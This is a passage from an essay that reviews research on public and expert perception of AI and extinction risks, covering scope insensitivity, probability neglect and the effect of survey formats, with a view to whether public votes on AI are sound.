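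Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, looked more closely at the same 1,100 members of the public. Across the 71 scenarios, perceived risk and benefit together accounted for 96% of the variation in overall value, and benefit again counted for more. The perceived likelihood of a scenario was not significantly related to how people valued it.

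That need not be probability neglect, the tendency to react to how bad an outcome would be with little regard to how likely it is. The question about value asked people to suppose that the scenario had come true, so its likelihood should have made no difference. The question about risk had no such condition, and its correlation with likelihood was only 0.15 for the public and 0.04 for the experts. These figures don't prove that anyone ignored the odds, because likely scenarios can be harmless. If the figures did prove it, they would count against the experts too.

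### The one statement about extinction

Only one of the 71 statements describes human extinction. The public rated its likelihood at −20 on average, and the experts rated it at −76. The six answer options are scored −100, −60, −20, 20, 60 and 100, so the public's average matches the option just on the unlikely side of the middle, while the experts' average lies between the two lowest options. This large disagreement is in the direction that people who distrust public votes would predict.

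The ratings of overall value are stranger, because the public rated AI that destroys humanity (−43) as less bad than AI that supervises people's private lives (−51) or AI that criminals misuse (−66). The experts also rated criminal misuse as worse than extinction, but the difference between their ratings is small enough to be due to chance.

Taken literally, this would be an extreme failure to respond to scale. For the public's average to be −43, more than a quarter of those who rated the statement must have chosen something other than the most negative option. Some of them may really feel that way about humanity, but it seems more likely that many were answering quickly. The typical lay participant finished the whole survey, including 75 scenario ratings and a set of personality questions, in under ten minutes, which leaves less than eight seconds per rating. Others may have found the scenario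 too far-fetched to take seriously and marked it near the middle, although they were told to suppose that it had happened.

The lowest score on the six-point scale is −100, so a person who gives that score to mass surveillance can't rate extinction any lower, even if she thinks extinction is a million times worse. The scale therefore can't show whether people's concern grows in proportion to the number of deaths, though this limit can't explain why extinction scored better than surveillance.

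### Placing AI on the map of hazards

Brauner and colleagues borrowed rating scales from the older surveys but left out most of the qualities those surveys measured, such as dread, controllability and how well science understands a hazard. Their results therefore can't show where AI falls on the axes of dread risk and unknown risk.

The Basel Risk Norms come closer. Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2024), in *Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception*, collected ratings of 1,004 sources of risk, including vaccination, nuclear energy and artificial intelligence. 1,506 people rated how risky or safe each source was, and another 2,360 rated the sources on nine qualities similar to those in the 1979 survey. The nine qualities predicted about 82% of the variation in average risk ratings.

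The first of the two old factors held up better than the second. Dread and fatal consequences again formed a factor, which correlated 0.82 with perceived risk. But with so many hazards on the list, the qualities that used to define unknown risk no longer formed a clear group. Whether people thought a risk was new, or known to those exposed to it, was linked at least as closely to the dread factor. Hussain and colleagues conclude that two factors may oversimplify how people see risk. If so, calling AI "high on dread and high on the unknown" would rely on categories that may not quite fit how people see risks.

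Hussain and colleagues also tested a method that needs no rating questions. They used a large collection of word associations, in which people say what first comes to mind when they see a word, to predict how risky other people would find each item. These associations did nearly as well as the nine qualities, and the two together predicted 91% of the variation. The standard questions therefore miss something, and part of it seems to be a word's emotional associations and how common or familiar it is.

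Hussain and colleagues analyze the list as a whole and do not single out AI's scores on dread or the unknown. Those scores would be a poor guide to current opinion about catastrophe, because the researchers finished collecting the ratings in October 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT made AI part of many people's daily lives. Participants also saw only a word or two for each hazard, so the scores can't show whether a person who read "artificial intelligence" thought of a film recommendation or a robot uprising.

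### How people come to see AI as risky

Most research on how people see AI's risks concerns systems built for particular tasks. *A systematic literature review on risk perception of Artificial Narrow Intelligence* (2025) found 64 such studies, mainly about health, consumer behavior and finance. It identified familiarity, trust and privacy as important influences on how people see risk. Brauner and colleagues summarize this research as showing that people see less risk when they are familiar with a technology and trust it, and more when they worry about privacy.

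The review also found a lack of systematic research on how people form these views. The argument against public votes depends partly on where people's fears come from, and rating scores alone can't show that.

The evidence on knowledge is also mixed. Among the 1,100 Germans, those who felt readier to use AI saw slightly less risk in it. But Brauner and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Lee and colleagues in which people with more education and more knowledge of ChatGPT saw greater risks. Teaching the public about AI might therefore make people more or less worried. Familiarity with chatbots also probably doesn't help people judge the chance of an AI takeover, because using a chatbot to write emails gives them no experience of losing control of a far more capable system.

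Newer surveys still concentrate on ordinary uses. *Rethinking AI Literacy Education in Higher Education* (2026) describes a questionnaire in which people say how concerned they are about 12 named kinds of AI risk. They then read about ten realistic applications, without the risks being named, and say how risky each seems and how willing they would be to use it. This is a sensible way to study whether people notice risks in practice, but willingness to use a system is less relevant to catastrophic risks, because few people will ever decide whether to adopt a system that might kill everyone.

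Nobody seems to have surveyed people about AI catastrophes the way a 1979 survey asked about nuclear power. Such a study would describe several scenarios, such as a takeover by AI systems or an AI-assisted pandemic, and have people rate each one for dread, control, consent and scientific understanding. It would also ask how many people would die and, unlike the 1979 survey, how likely that was.

### What a gap between the groups can show

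The size and even the direction of the gap between experts and the public depend on which experts researchers ask. In 2024 US surveys for the Pew Research Center, McClain, Kennedy and colleagues found that 76% of AI experts expected AI to benefit them personally, compared with 24% of the public. But when Imagining the Digital Future, a research center at Elon University, compared the public with a different group of technology experts, the experts were more pessimistic on several subjects. For example, 70% of them expected AI's effect on wealth inequality to be more negative than positive, compared with 37% of the public.

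Some of these gaps may reflect different circumstances rather than disagreement. An AI researcher whose salary is rising and an illustrator who is losing clients can give opposite answers about whether AI will benefit them, and both can be right. The German survey has the same problem, because it asked about risk "for you personally". This matters less for questions about extinction, which would kill everyone.

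The German likelihood ratings, at least, concern events that will either happen or not by the mid-2030s. For instance, the public thought it more likely than the experts did that AI would write scientific articles independently (44 against 19). But even when the outcomes are known, it will be impossible to calculate how accurate either group was, because participants did not give probabilities. Someone who ticked the fifth of six boxes might have meant a 60% chance or a 90% chance.

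## Experiments on how people respond to the size of a disaster

Experimenters can avoid the limits of a rating scale by asking for an answer with no fixed maximum, such as an amount of money. They can also ask separate groups the same question but change the number in it. If the groups give the same answer, the number probably didn't matter to them.

### The bird study

The best-known experiment of this kind followed the 1989 oil spill from the tanker *Exxon Valdez* in Alaska. Exxon faced claims for the harm to nature, including the loss to people who would never visit that coast but cared about it. Economists estimate such losses with contingent valuation, a survey method in which people state what they would pay for something nobody sells. Exxon paid a research team to test the method, and Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues (1992) published the results in *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using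 Contingent Valuation*.

In the spring of 1991, 1,205 shoppers at two malls near Atlanta filled in a questionnaire about migrating waterfowl that die after landing in ponds of waste oil. They read about a plan to make the owners cover the ponds with wire nets and wrote down how much their household would pay for it. The researchers randomly gave each person one of three versions, in which the nets would save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds a year.

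| Birds saved each year | Usable answers | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 288 | $80 | $25 |
| 20,000 | 286 | $78 | $25 |
| 200,000 | 281 | $88 | $25 |

On average, people offered 10% more to save 100 times as many birds, and that difference could be due to chance. Individual answers varied so widely, from $0 to $1,550, that the researchers would have needed at least twice as many people to confirm a difference of this size.

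Exxon stood to gain from this result, because a method that fails such a simple test is poor evidence for a large damages bill. But William Desvousges, who led the work, later wrote that he had expected the survey to pass. The study also influenced an expert panel convened by the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration. In 1993, the panel called for such surveys to include a similar comparison, known as a scope test.

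### Why the answers barely moved

Daniel Kahneman and colleagues later suggested that readers picture a single bird struggling in the oil, and that the amount they offer depends on how the picture makes them feel. The picture is much the same whether they read about 2,000 birds or 200,000.

Kahneman and Jack Knetsch had earlier proposed that people in these surveys are buying moral satisfaction, the good feeling of having contributed, which a small program can supply as well as a large one. Some economists reply that motives don't matter. If a woman really would pay $80 for that feeling, the program is worth $80 to her. That reply may be good enough for calculating damages, but it doesn't help a public that has to choose between programs, since the feeling gives people no reason to pick the one that saves more.

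The survey's design may also help explain why the number of birds had so little effect on people's answers. In early trials, many people estimated what the program would cost instead of what it was worth to them, and several worried that children might fall into the ponds. Desvousges and colleagues changed the wording in response. If some shoppers still named a fair share of the cost of the netting, the number of birds would not have affected their answers.

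Richard Carson, an economist who uses the method, adds in *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope* (1997) that the questionnaires labeled the three programs as saving "much less than 1%", "less than 1%" and "about 2%" of the birds, so shoppers who looked at the percentages saw three small numbers. He also doubts that people stopped in a shopping mall give a survey close attention. When he reanalyzed the data without the highest and lowest 10% of answers, he found that people did offer more when the program saved a larger share of the birds. Even so, he thinks anyone willing to accept a quick mall survey as evidence should probably count this one in favor of insensitivity to scope.

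Carson's main reply is that the bird study is unusual. He lists 31 studies since 1984 in which separate groups were asked to value different amounts of something, and the groups asked about larger amounts offered significantly more. The topics include wetlands, spotted owls, drinking water and deaths in car accidents. Carson co-wrote six of the studies and reanalyzed the data for two others, but other researchers did more than 20 of them. He found only a handful of studies that clearly failed to show this pattern, and most of those had small samples or poorly designed questions.

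People sometimes had a sensible reason for not offering more. In one Kentucky study, participants valued a plan to preserve all the state's horse farms less than a plan to preserve 75% of them, probably because they doubted that anyone could save them all. Voters might have similar doubts about a program that promises to prevent a global catastrophe, and researchers could easily mistake the resulting low support for indifference to the number of deaths.

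### Some response and a proportionate one

A survey passes a scope test if people offer more money for a larger benefit, even if the increase is small. In one of the experiments that Carson reanalyzed, people offered an average of about $29 to protect a single wilderness area and $79 to protect all 57 areas in the region. The single area made up about 10% of the total wilderness area, so people offered less than three times as much money to protect roughly ten times as much land. Carson counts this as clear evidence that people respond to scope.

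Another pair of researchers, Schkade and Payne, gave the bird questionnaire to 87 people who explained their thinking aloud as they answered. Carson fitted an equation to their answers:

log(payment) = 3.07 + 0.0034 × thousands of birds saved

Going from 2,000 birds to 200,000 adds about 0.67 to the natural logarithm of the payment, which roughly doubles the payment. This also passes the test, even though the number of birds rose a hundredfold.

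Payments to protect a hundred times as many birds may not need to be a hundred times as large. Someone may care mainly that the species survives, and a household that would pay $80 for one program can't pay $8,000 for another. The 1993 panel warned against "inadequate responsiveness" without specifying what would be adequate. In 2012 Desvousges and two colleagues proposed criteria for adequacy and found that nearly all earlier studies lacked the data needed to apply them. They also criticized a 2009 study, and its researchers defended it in *On the adequacy of scope test results* (Chapman, Bishop and colleagues, 2016).

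The case for a proportionate response is much stronger when human lives are at stake. The second life saved is worth as much as the first to the person who lives it, and a government choosing between two programs at the same price doesn't have to spend more to save more people. Carson's studies refute the claim that people ignore scale altogether, but they don't show whether people respond to it enough when choosing between disasters.

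### The same lives in a larger tragedy

Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues (1997), in *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life*, directly tested choices about human lives. They suspected that each additional death matters less to people as the total grows, just as a candle noticeably brightens a dark room but makes little difference in a bright one. They called this psychophysical numbing.

They cite an earlier experiment in which people judged the death tolls of wars, and the answers followed a power function:

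perceived size = k × (number of deaths)^0.32

Here k is a constant that depends on the scale people use. If the equation holds over a wide range, a war that kills 1,000 times as many people seems only about nine times as large. This numbing depended heavily on how the researchers presented the casualties. When they gave the same casualties as deaths per day instead of deaths per war, the exponent rose to 0.99, which is almost exactly proportional.

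In the main experiment, 162 students at the University of Oregon read about cholera in camps for Rwandan refugees. A country could send a plane that would purify enough water to keep about 1,500 people alive each day. The camps held either 11,000 or 250,000 refugees. In a small camp, the plane would increase the share of clean water needs being met by 45 percentage points, for instance from 5% to 50%. In a large camp, the same water would increase that share by only 2 points. The students chose to send the plane to the small camps 93% of the time and to the large ones 59% of the time.

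These figures leave out the 17% of students who wrongly believed that the plane would save more people in a small camp. The rest might have had practical reasons for their choice, such as fear of riots or reinfection in a crowded camp with too little water. But those dangers should have mattered less in large camps that already had 93% of the water they needed, and the students marked down those camps just as much. In a smaller study with a similar choice, 44% of students said outright that it was better to save 4,500 lives in the small camp than 4,500 in the large one, while only 14% preferred the large camp.

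Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues also asked 165 students how many lives a new treatment would have to save each year to deserve a $10 million grant. Most set a higher number when the disease killed more people. Their median answer was 9,000 lives for a disease that killed 15,000 people a year and 100,000 lives for one that killed 290,000. These medians imply paying up to about $1,100 to save a life from the first disease but only $100 to save one from the second.

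Then the same students saw three treatments side by side, with the number of lives each would save, and had to rank them. Most now put the treatment that saved the most lives first, although it helped only 7% of the victims of the disease it treated. About 16% consistently preferred to save a larger proportion of victims. Many students who had seemed insensitive to the numbers could use them well once the numbers were easy to compare. A referendum usually puts a single proposal to the public, which makes such comparisons harder, while an assembly could ask for several options in one table.

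The plane in the camp study always saved the same number of people, so the study shows that people value a rescue less when many others remain in danger. This is a narrower finding than numbness to mass death. *Compassion fade and the challenge of environmental conservation* treats this preference for saving a high proportion of those in danger separately from the findings that compassion levels off as the number of victims grows and sometimes even falls. The distinction matters for AI because a measure that prevents a takeover by AI systems would save everyone the takeover would have killed. A preference for high proportions could therefore increase support for the measure, even if people were numb to the total number of lives at stake.

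### Extinction and near-extinction

The philosopher Derek Parfit devised a comparison that separates the number of deaths from the loss of humanity's future. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, put a version of it to the public, with three outcomes:

- A: there is no catastrophe.
- B: a catastrophe immediately kills 80% of the world's population.
- C: a catastrophe immediately kills 100% of the world's population.

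Most people ranked A as the best and C as the worst, from 66% in a group of Oxford students to 88% in a US sample. The researchers then asked these people whether the difference between A and B was greater than that between B and C. In a world of 8 billion people, B kills 6.4 billion more than A, and C kills 1.6 billion more than B. Anyone who counts only these deaths should find the first difference four times as large. But humanity could recover from B, while C would also prevent every life that might have followed. Parfit thought this made the second difference greater, and Schubert and colleagues describe people who agree with him as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

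Only 23% of the British respondents who gave the expected ranking found extinction uniquely bad. Other groups answered the same question after reading either a reminder to consider the long-term consequences or a statement that humanity, if it survived, would have a very long future without war, crime or depression.

| Group | No prompt | Reminder of the long term | Very good future |
|---|---|---|---|
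| British public | 23% | 50% | 77% |
| US public | 19% | 39% | 67% |
| Oxford students | 37% | not tested | 77% |

Schubert and colleagues suspected that people were focusing on the victims, so they also tried versions with less direct harm. When the victims were zebras instead of humans, the share who found extinction uniquely bad rose to 44% in Britain and 35% in the US. When the catastrophe made people sterile instead of killing them, the share rose to 47% in Britain, but the smaller rise in the US could have been due to chance.

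Unlike the answers in the bird study, the majority's answer here is correct by the count of deaths. A critic who calls it an error has to make the moral claim that people should also count those who would have been born later. The researchers asked another sample of Americans whether the world gets better when a happy person is added to it, and the average answer was close to the middle of the scale. Those who thought it does get better were somewhat more likely to find extinction bad.

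Moral views about whether future people count can matter more than disagreements about probability. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has conservatively estimated that humanity's future could contain 10^16 lives. On that figure, a one-in-a-million chance of extinction means an expected loss of 10 billion lives, more than the number of people now alive. If only people alive today count, the expected loss is 8,000 lives.

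A short reminder about the future doubled the share of respondents who found extinction uniquely bad, which suggests that many hadn't considered the future before. People who did better on a test of reflective thinking were also more likely to find extinction uniquely bad. But the reminder may have hinted at the answer the researchers were looking for. Half of the British respondents who read it still didn't find extinction uniquely bad, and they probably hadn't forgotten the future, since they had just read about it.

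A study by Schubert and colleagues gives limited support to Yudkowsky's remark that people respond to extinction by wondering whether humanity deserves to survive. Of 183 Americans asked whether human extinction would be bad, 78% said it would. The other 22% are a substantial minority, but the yes-or-no question doesn't show their reasons. Most participants felt strongly that humanity should prevent its extinction.

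### How high people rank preventing extinction

When researchers ask about extinction alone, people want governments to do more about it. *Public Opinion about Existential Risk*, a 2018 online survey of 395 Americans, asked people to rate the priority that governments give extinction and the priority they should give it, from 0 (no resources) to 10 (top priority). The median ratings were 2.5 and 6.2. Forty-nine people volunteered that they rarely or never thought about the subject. A reader of the results pointed out that people might well give similar answers about education or health care, since the question didn't make them choose between priorities.

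In *Beliefs about the end of humanity*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2024) asked about trade-offs more directly, in five studies with 2,147 people in the US and China. Participants considered preventing extinction a priority and thought it deserved far more resources. But the Americans' median estimate of the chance of extinction this century was 5%, and participants thought the chance would have to be higher than that for prevention to be the top priority.

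A 5% chance of killing 8 billion people amounts to 400 million expected deaths. People who rank that risk below other problems may be showing the neglect of scale that the bird study suggested, or they may doubt that governments can do much about it. Such doubt could make the ranking reasonable, because spending an extra billion dollars on a smaller problem with a known remedy may save more lives than spending it on a larger one without any. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to tell people how much each program reduces the risk.

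People may also give AI less priority as a risk because it doesn't come to mind. In 2024 Rethink Priorities, a research organization, asked 1,452 British adults to name the three things most likely to cause human extinction within 100 years. It estimated that 9% of the public would name AI, compared with 58% for climate change and 42% for nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction.

### Too little concern or too much

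In a 2008 essay, Yudkowsky applies the research on birds and refugees to global risks. He argues that nobody can feel a thousand times the grief of one funeral, so people don't become ten times as determined to prevent a disaster when its likely toll rises from 10 million deaths to 100 million.

If he is right, the public will tend to do too little about the largest risks. If concern follows the power function from the study of wars, a disaster that would kill 10 million people arouses only about nine times as much concern as one that would kill 10,000, which is less than 1% as much concern per death. Voters who reacted this way would demand strict rules for the smaller danger but far too little protection against the larger one.

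Insensitivity to scale should make voters react too weakly to the risk of extinction. This weakens the case for a common fear about public votes on AI, that voters will panic about extinction and ban a useful technology. Someone who expects panic needs a different reason, such as evidence that people exaggerate small probabilities.

However, the prediction is only about large disasters compared with small ones, so overall concern could still be too high. The shoppers who offered $88 for 200,000 birds may have offered too little, or those who offered $80 for 2,000 may have offered too much. Voters may also be numb to the benefits of a technology. If saving 10 million lives with new medicines feels much like saving 100,000, they will undervalue the benefits lost under a ban on AI and could be too willing to support one.

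The alarm about reactor disasters in the 1979 survey suggests that numbness also has limits, although respondents may still have reacted less than proportionately to the number of deaths they imagined.

*The Paradox of Doom* (2025), a paper in economic theory, offers another possible reason for neglect. It argues that people who come to believe in a higher risk of extinction become more impatient, because they have less reason to invest in a future that may not arrive. Caring about their children's future gives parents some reason to invest beyond their own lifetimes, but extinction would kill the children too. Warnings about extinction could therefore make people less willing to pay to prevent it. This result comes from a model, and it would take experiments to show whether real warnings have that effect.

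### Whether experts and officials do better

Insensitivity to scale counts against voting only if the people who would decide instead are less prone to it. The experiments about birds and refugees don't test this, because their participants were shoppers and students. Some of the students imagined that they were government officials, but this doesn't show how real officials would respond.

Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues give anecdotes, such as Ronald Reagan's assertion that a $4.6 billion jobs program would add "virtually nothing" to the federal budget. They also describe activists who placed 38,000 pairs of shoes around the US Capitol, one for each American killed by gunfire in a year, because they thought the number alone would not move members of Congress. In *Psychic Numbing and Genocide*, Slovic (2006) asks why good people ignore mass murder, and suggests that people who would make a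 great effort to rescue one person often become indifferent when that person is one of many. Governments have failed to stop genocides, which fits this account, but they may also have stayed out because intervening was costly or against their interests.

The 1979 survey offers some evidence on the other side, since risk assessors' scores followed annual deaths much more closely than lay people's did. But the assessors were rating familiar hazards such as cars and surgery, and they may not do as well with disasters that nobody has seen.

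Schubert and colleagues also put Parfit's comparison to people who considered reducing existential risk their most important cause. Without any prompt, 24 of the 28 who gave the expected ranking (86%) found extinction uniquely bad, compared with 23% of the British public. The researchers recruited these participants through a newsletter and online groups devoted to the cause, so most had probably seen the argument about future generations before. Many may have joined because they already agreed with it.

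## Experiments on how people judge small probabilities

A voter who correctly weighs the size of a disaster will still choose badly if she greatly misjudges its probability. Psychologists have often tested how well people judge probabilities by asking about causes of death, because they can check the answers against public health statistics.

### Forty-one causes of death

In *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978) asked college students and members of the League of Women Voters how many Americans die each year from each of 41 causes. As a starting point, the researchers told one group that motor vehicle accidents kill 50,000 people a year and another group that electrocution kills 1,000.

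Both groups' estimates were far too high for rare causes. A copy of the results that richarddmorey posted online includes these three:

| Cause | Actual deaths per year | Typical estimate, starting from car accidents | Typical estimate, starting from electrocution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallpox | 0 | 88 | 37 |
| Poisoning by vitamins | 1 | 237 | 44 |
| Botulism | 2 | 379 | 88 |

The first group's typical estimate for botulism was about 190 times the true number. The second group started from a smaller number and gave a much lower estimate, but it was still 44 times the true number.

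People underestimated deaths from common causes. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1985) report in *Behavioral Decision Theory Perspectives on Protective Behavior* that participants thought accidents killed as many people as diseases, when diseases killed about 15 times as many. Participants also wrongly thought homicide killed more people than diabetes. Among causes that kill about equally often, they gave higher numbers to dramatic ones, such as fires and natural disasters, than to those that kill one person at a time and are often not fatal.

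Lichtenstein and colleagues suggested that availability explains much of this bias, since people hear more about some kinds of death and find them easier to remember or imagine. Telling participants to avoid these sources of bias didn't help them correct their answers.

News coverage may be one reason people misjudge how common different causes of death are. In 1979 Barbara Combs and Slovic counted reports of deaths in two American newspapers and found about three times as many articles on homicide as on all diseases, although diseases killed about 100 times as many people. People also tended to overestimate deaths from the causes that the papers covered heavily. That doesn't prove the coverage misled them, because editors may choose stories that readers already find gripping.

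People's tendency to overestimate deaths from rare causes and underestimate deaths from common ones may have a more mundane explanation. Guesses about botulism deaths can't go below zero but can run into the thousands, so careless answers push the average up. People who are unsure also tend to pick a number in the middle of the range, which is a form of regression toward the average.

*Surprisingly Rational* (2012) explains several biases in judgment as sound reasoning plus random noise. Suppose people judge how likely an event is by counting cases in memory, and d is the chance that they misread any one case. If the true probability is p, then:

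average estimate = (1 − 2d) × p + d

When d is 5%, people will on average judge a 1-in-1,000 event to be about 5% likely and a 90% event to be about 86% likely, even without frightening headlines.

Surveys on harmless subjects show similar errors. Danielle Navarro, in *Some notes on probability judgement* (2025), objects to a viral claim that Americans think one in five people are transgender, saying that nobody really believes this. An average can misrepresent what most people think. If 95 people say 1% and five careless ones say 50%, the average is about 3.5%, more than three times what nearly everyone said.

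In *Judgments of Risk Frequencies*, Hertwig, Pachur and Kurzenhäuser (2005) asked people which of two risks causes more deaths, and compared several explanations of how they chose. One explanation was that people recall cases among their family, friends and acquaintances. Another was that they have a rough sense of the real frequencies, but their estimates are pulled toward the average. These two explanations fitted people's choices about equally well.

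Availability still better explains mistakes about particular hazards, such as thinking that homicide kills more people than diabetes. But if people overestimate rare causes of death in large part because of ordinary error, a high estimate of a remote AI risk doesn't show that they are afraid of AI. They might overestimate any remote risk by a similar amount.

### Paying to avoid a shock

People can also know a probability and pay it little attention. Sunstein calls this probability neglect, and he relies heavily on an experiment by Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee (2001), *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*. They asked people how much they would pay to avoid a chance of losing $20, or a chance of a painful but harmless electric shock. These were the typical answers:

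| Outcome to avoid | 1% chance | 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Losing $20 | $1 | $18 |
| Painful electric shock | $7 | $10 |

People offered 18 times as much to avoid a 99% chance of losing cash as to avoid a 1% chance. They offered $7 to avoid a 1% chance of a shock and $10 to avoid a 99% chance, which is less than one and a half times as much. If avoiding a nearly certain shock is worth $10, avoiding a 1% chance of one should be worth about 10 cents, so $7 is about 70 times too much.

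In a small study, Sunstein asked law students what they would pay to remove a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. When he described the risk plainly, the median offer was $25 for a 1-in-1,000,000 chance of cancer and $100 for a 1-in-100,000 chance. When he vividly described death from the cancer, the median was $100 for both risks.

He concludes that strong emotions lead people to focus on the worst case, and that governments should build institutions that direct attention to large risks. In a later article, he argues that governments should also reduce fear, even when it is unjustified, if the benefits outweigh the costs.

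Emotion may not explain all of the difference between the shock and the cash. A person who might lose $20 can start from $20 and scale it down, whereas most people don't know what avoiding a shock is worth. The experiment also had different people price the 1% and 99% chances. As with the birds, people might have paid more attention to the probability if they had seen both chances together.

It's also unclear whether people respond to the risk of extinction as they do to the risk of the shock. They may well ignore the odds if they picture their children dying, but if extinction seems abstract to them, which the research on numbness suggests is possible, they may not feel enough to overreact.

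### When people treat a small chance as zero

In daily life, people often ignore rare dangers. Maier, Harris and colleagues (2024), in *Introducing the Extinction Gambling Task*, summarize research in which people learn about a rare event by making repeated choices and seeing what happens. They tend to act as if the event were rarer than it is. One likely reason is that many of them have never seen it. If something has a 1% chance of happening on each try, there is about a 61% chance that it won't happen in 50 tries:

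0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61

People show the same neglect when deciding whether to buy flood insurance. Slovic and colleagues report that few people in flood-prone areas of the US bought it, even though the government heavily subsidized it. Most of those interviewed expected no government aid after a disaster, so counting on a bailout doesn't explain their decision. In laboratory experiments, people preferred to insure against likely, small losses and tended to reject insurance against rare, large ones. They seemed to see insurance as an investment that should pay out from time to time. They also said they didn't want to worry about unlikely hazards, which is understandable, because worrying about every remote danger would leave little time for anything else.

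This reluctance isn't fixed. In *Valuing insurance against small probability risks* (2024), an analysis that combines many studies, people's valuations of insurance varied with the country, the type of hazard and whether the study took place in a laboratory. Presenting the risk over a longer period can also help. A flood with a 1% chance of happening each year has a 22% chance of happening at least once in 25 years:

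1 − 0.99²⁵ ≈ 0.22

Slovic and colleagues found that this longer view made people more willing to protect themselves. They found the same with seat belts. The chance of a fatal accident was about 1 in 3.5 million for a single car trip, but about 1% over a lifetime of about 40,000 trips.

Morris (2023), in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, written with the Forecasting Research Institute, a group that studies predictions, says that people usually underweight or ignore very unlikely events but overweight them when asked to consider them. The risk communication consultant Peter Sandman, in *Car Crashes and Mass Extinction Events* (2016), thinks people exaggerate the risk of unlikely disasters that outrage them and dismiss the rest.

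If Morris is right, surveys are a poor guide to how much the public worries about AI from day to day, because the question makes people think about the danger. A referendum campaign would also keep people thinking about the danger for months.

Maier and colleagues also tested how people handle a risk of "extinction" when they know the odds. In their game, 157 people chose 100 times between a safe lottery that paid up to 1 penny and a risky one that paid up to 10 pence but had a 5% chance of ending all further winnings. After extinction, players kept their earlier winnings in one version of the game and lost them in the other. Halfway through, players chose the risky lottery about 47% of the time in the first version and 10% in the second.

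The players understood that the second kind of extinction was worse, and their choices in that version were close to the best strategy. But a 5% risk of losing a few pounds is very different from a tiny risk to everyone, and the players didn't have to estimate the odds themselves.

### Availability cascades and unprecedented disasters

Timur Kuran and Sunstein (1999), in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, use availability to help explain why beliefs about danger spread as people rely on one another's views. Some people repeat an alarming claim only because they don't want to seem callous. Hearing the claim more often makes it easier to recall and seem more plausible, so more people repeat it. Activists whom Kuran and Sunstein call "availability entrepreneurs" can start this process deliberately.

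Their best-known example is Love Canal, a neighborhood in New York State built near a buried chemical dump. In the late 1970s, claims that the waste was making residents ill received national publicity, and the federal government began an aggressive program to clean up abandoned waste sites. Studies that found little evidence of harm did not reduce the residents' anxiety.

A cascade can spread a true belief as well as a false one, so finding a cascade behind public fear of AI wouldn't show that the fear is mistaken. Indifference can spread in much the same way if worried people stay quiet because nobody around them seems concerned.

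The legal scholar Jonathan Wiener (2016), in *The Tragedy of the Uncommons*, argues that people neglect the rarest catastrophes because they have no examples to recall. Societies learn to control familiar dangers after suffering from them a few times. They can't learn this way from a disaster that has never happened, and a bad enough disaster would leave nobody to apply the lessons. Wiener adds that people grow numb to mass death, and that the threat of punishment does little to deter those responsible if no courts would survive. He therefore expects experts to worry more than the public about such risks, whereas the public worries more than experts about nuclear power.

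An experiment by Slovic and colleagues supports the idea that people overlook what doesn't come to mind. The researchers showed participants a diagram of the reasons a car might not start and asked how complete it was. Those who saw a version with half of the causes removed rated it about as complete as others rated the full version. Experienced mechanics were only slightly better at noticing the gaps.

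AI only partly fits Wiener's account, because films have made one version of an AI takeover easy to imagine. People may find it much harder to imagine versions that wouldn't suit a film.

### Five percent or one in 15 million

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which experts and superforecasters (generalists with a proven record of accurate short-term forecasts) estimated catastrophic risks. In a survey alongside the tournament, it put some of the same questions to 912 college graduates. When asked for percentages, the graduates' median estimates were a 5% chance that humanity would be extinct by 2100 and a 2% chance that AI would cause its extinction by then. Both figures fell between those of the superforecasters (1% and 0.38%) and the experts (6% and 3%).

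The researchers then surveyed people from the same sample again. They first listed ten events with known probabilities, including a coin landing on tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning over a lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). They then asked people to fill in X in a "1-in-X chance" of each catastrophe.

| Risk by 2100 | Median as a percentage | Median as "1 in X" | Ratio |
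|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

In a world of 8 billion people, a 2% chance of extinction means 160 million expected deaths, while a 1 in 30 million chance means about 270.

Besides the new format, people also saw the list of examples, most of which they probably hadn't thought about before, and they had already answered the question once. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, an interview published by Rodriguez and Harris (2024), Karger, the institute's research director, mainly credits the examples. When the researchers later removed the lowest-probability examples, several people chose the lowest number that remained. To separate the causes, researchers could randomly assign people to answer in percentages or as "1 in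 X", with or without examples.

The 2% answer may not be a real belief, because many people seem to use a small percentage to mean "unlikely" rather than one in 50. Karger recalls an interview in which Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist about the risk of human extinction from AI but put the chance at about 15%. If someone thinks of 15% as optimistic, their number is a poor guide to how worried they are.

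But 1 in 15 million is hard to take literally too. The philosopher Toby Ord estimates a chance of about 1 in a million that an asteroid or comet destroys humanity's future in the next century, and that is only one of many dangers. Such long odds also imply extreme confidence. Slovic and colleagues report that in a follow-up to the causes-of-death study, people said which of two causes killed more people and gave the odds that they were right. When they gave odds of 10,000 to 1, they were wrong about 10% of the time.

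Most respondents probably had no precise number in mind, and each method turned a vague sense that extinction was possible but unlikely into a different figure. Their beliefs about how the risk from AI compared with the total risk may have been more stable. When people used "1 in X" instead of percentages, the estimates fell by a factor of more than half a million, but the median for AI only went from 40% to 50% of the median for extinction from all causes. These medians can't show what any individual thought.

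In *Judged Lethality*, Fischhoff and MacGregor (1983) asked people how deadly various illnesses and other causes of death were, using four mathematically equivalent questions. People's estimates varied enormously with the question, but the order of the causes stayed much the same and was fairly close to the order in health statistics.

The experiment also makes Wiener's prediction hard to test. When the graduates answered in percentages, their estimates were close to the experts', so they showed little sign of neglecting extinction. When they answered in the form "1 in X", they looked far more complacent than the experts, who had not used that format.

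### Whether experts would change their answers

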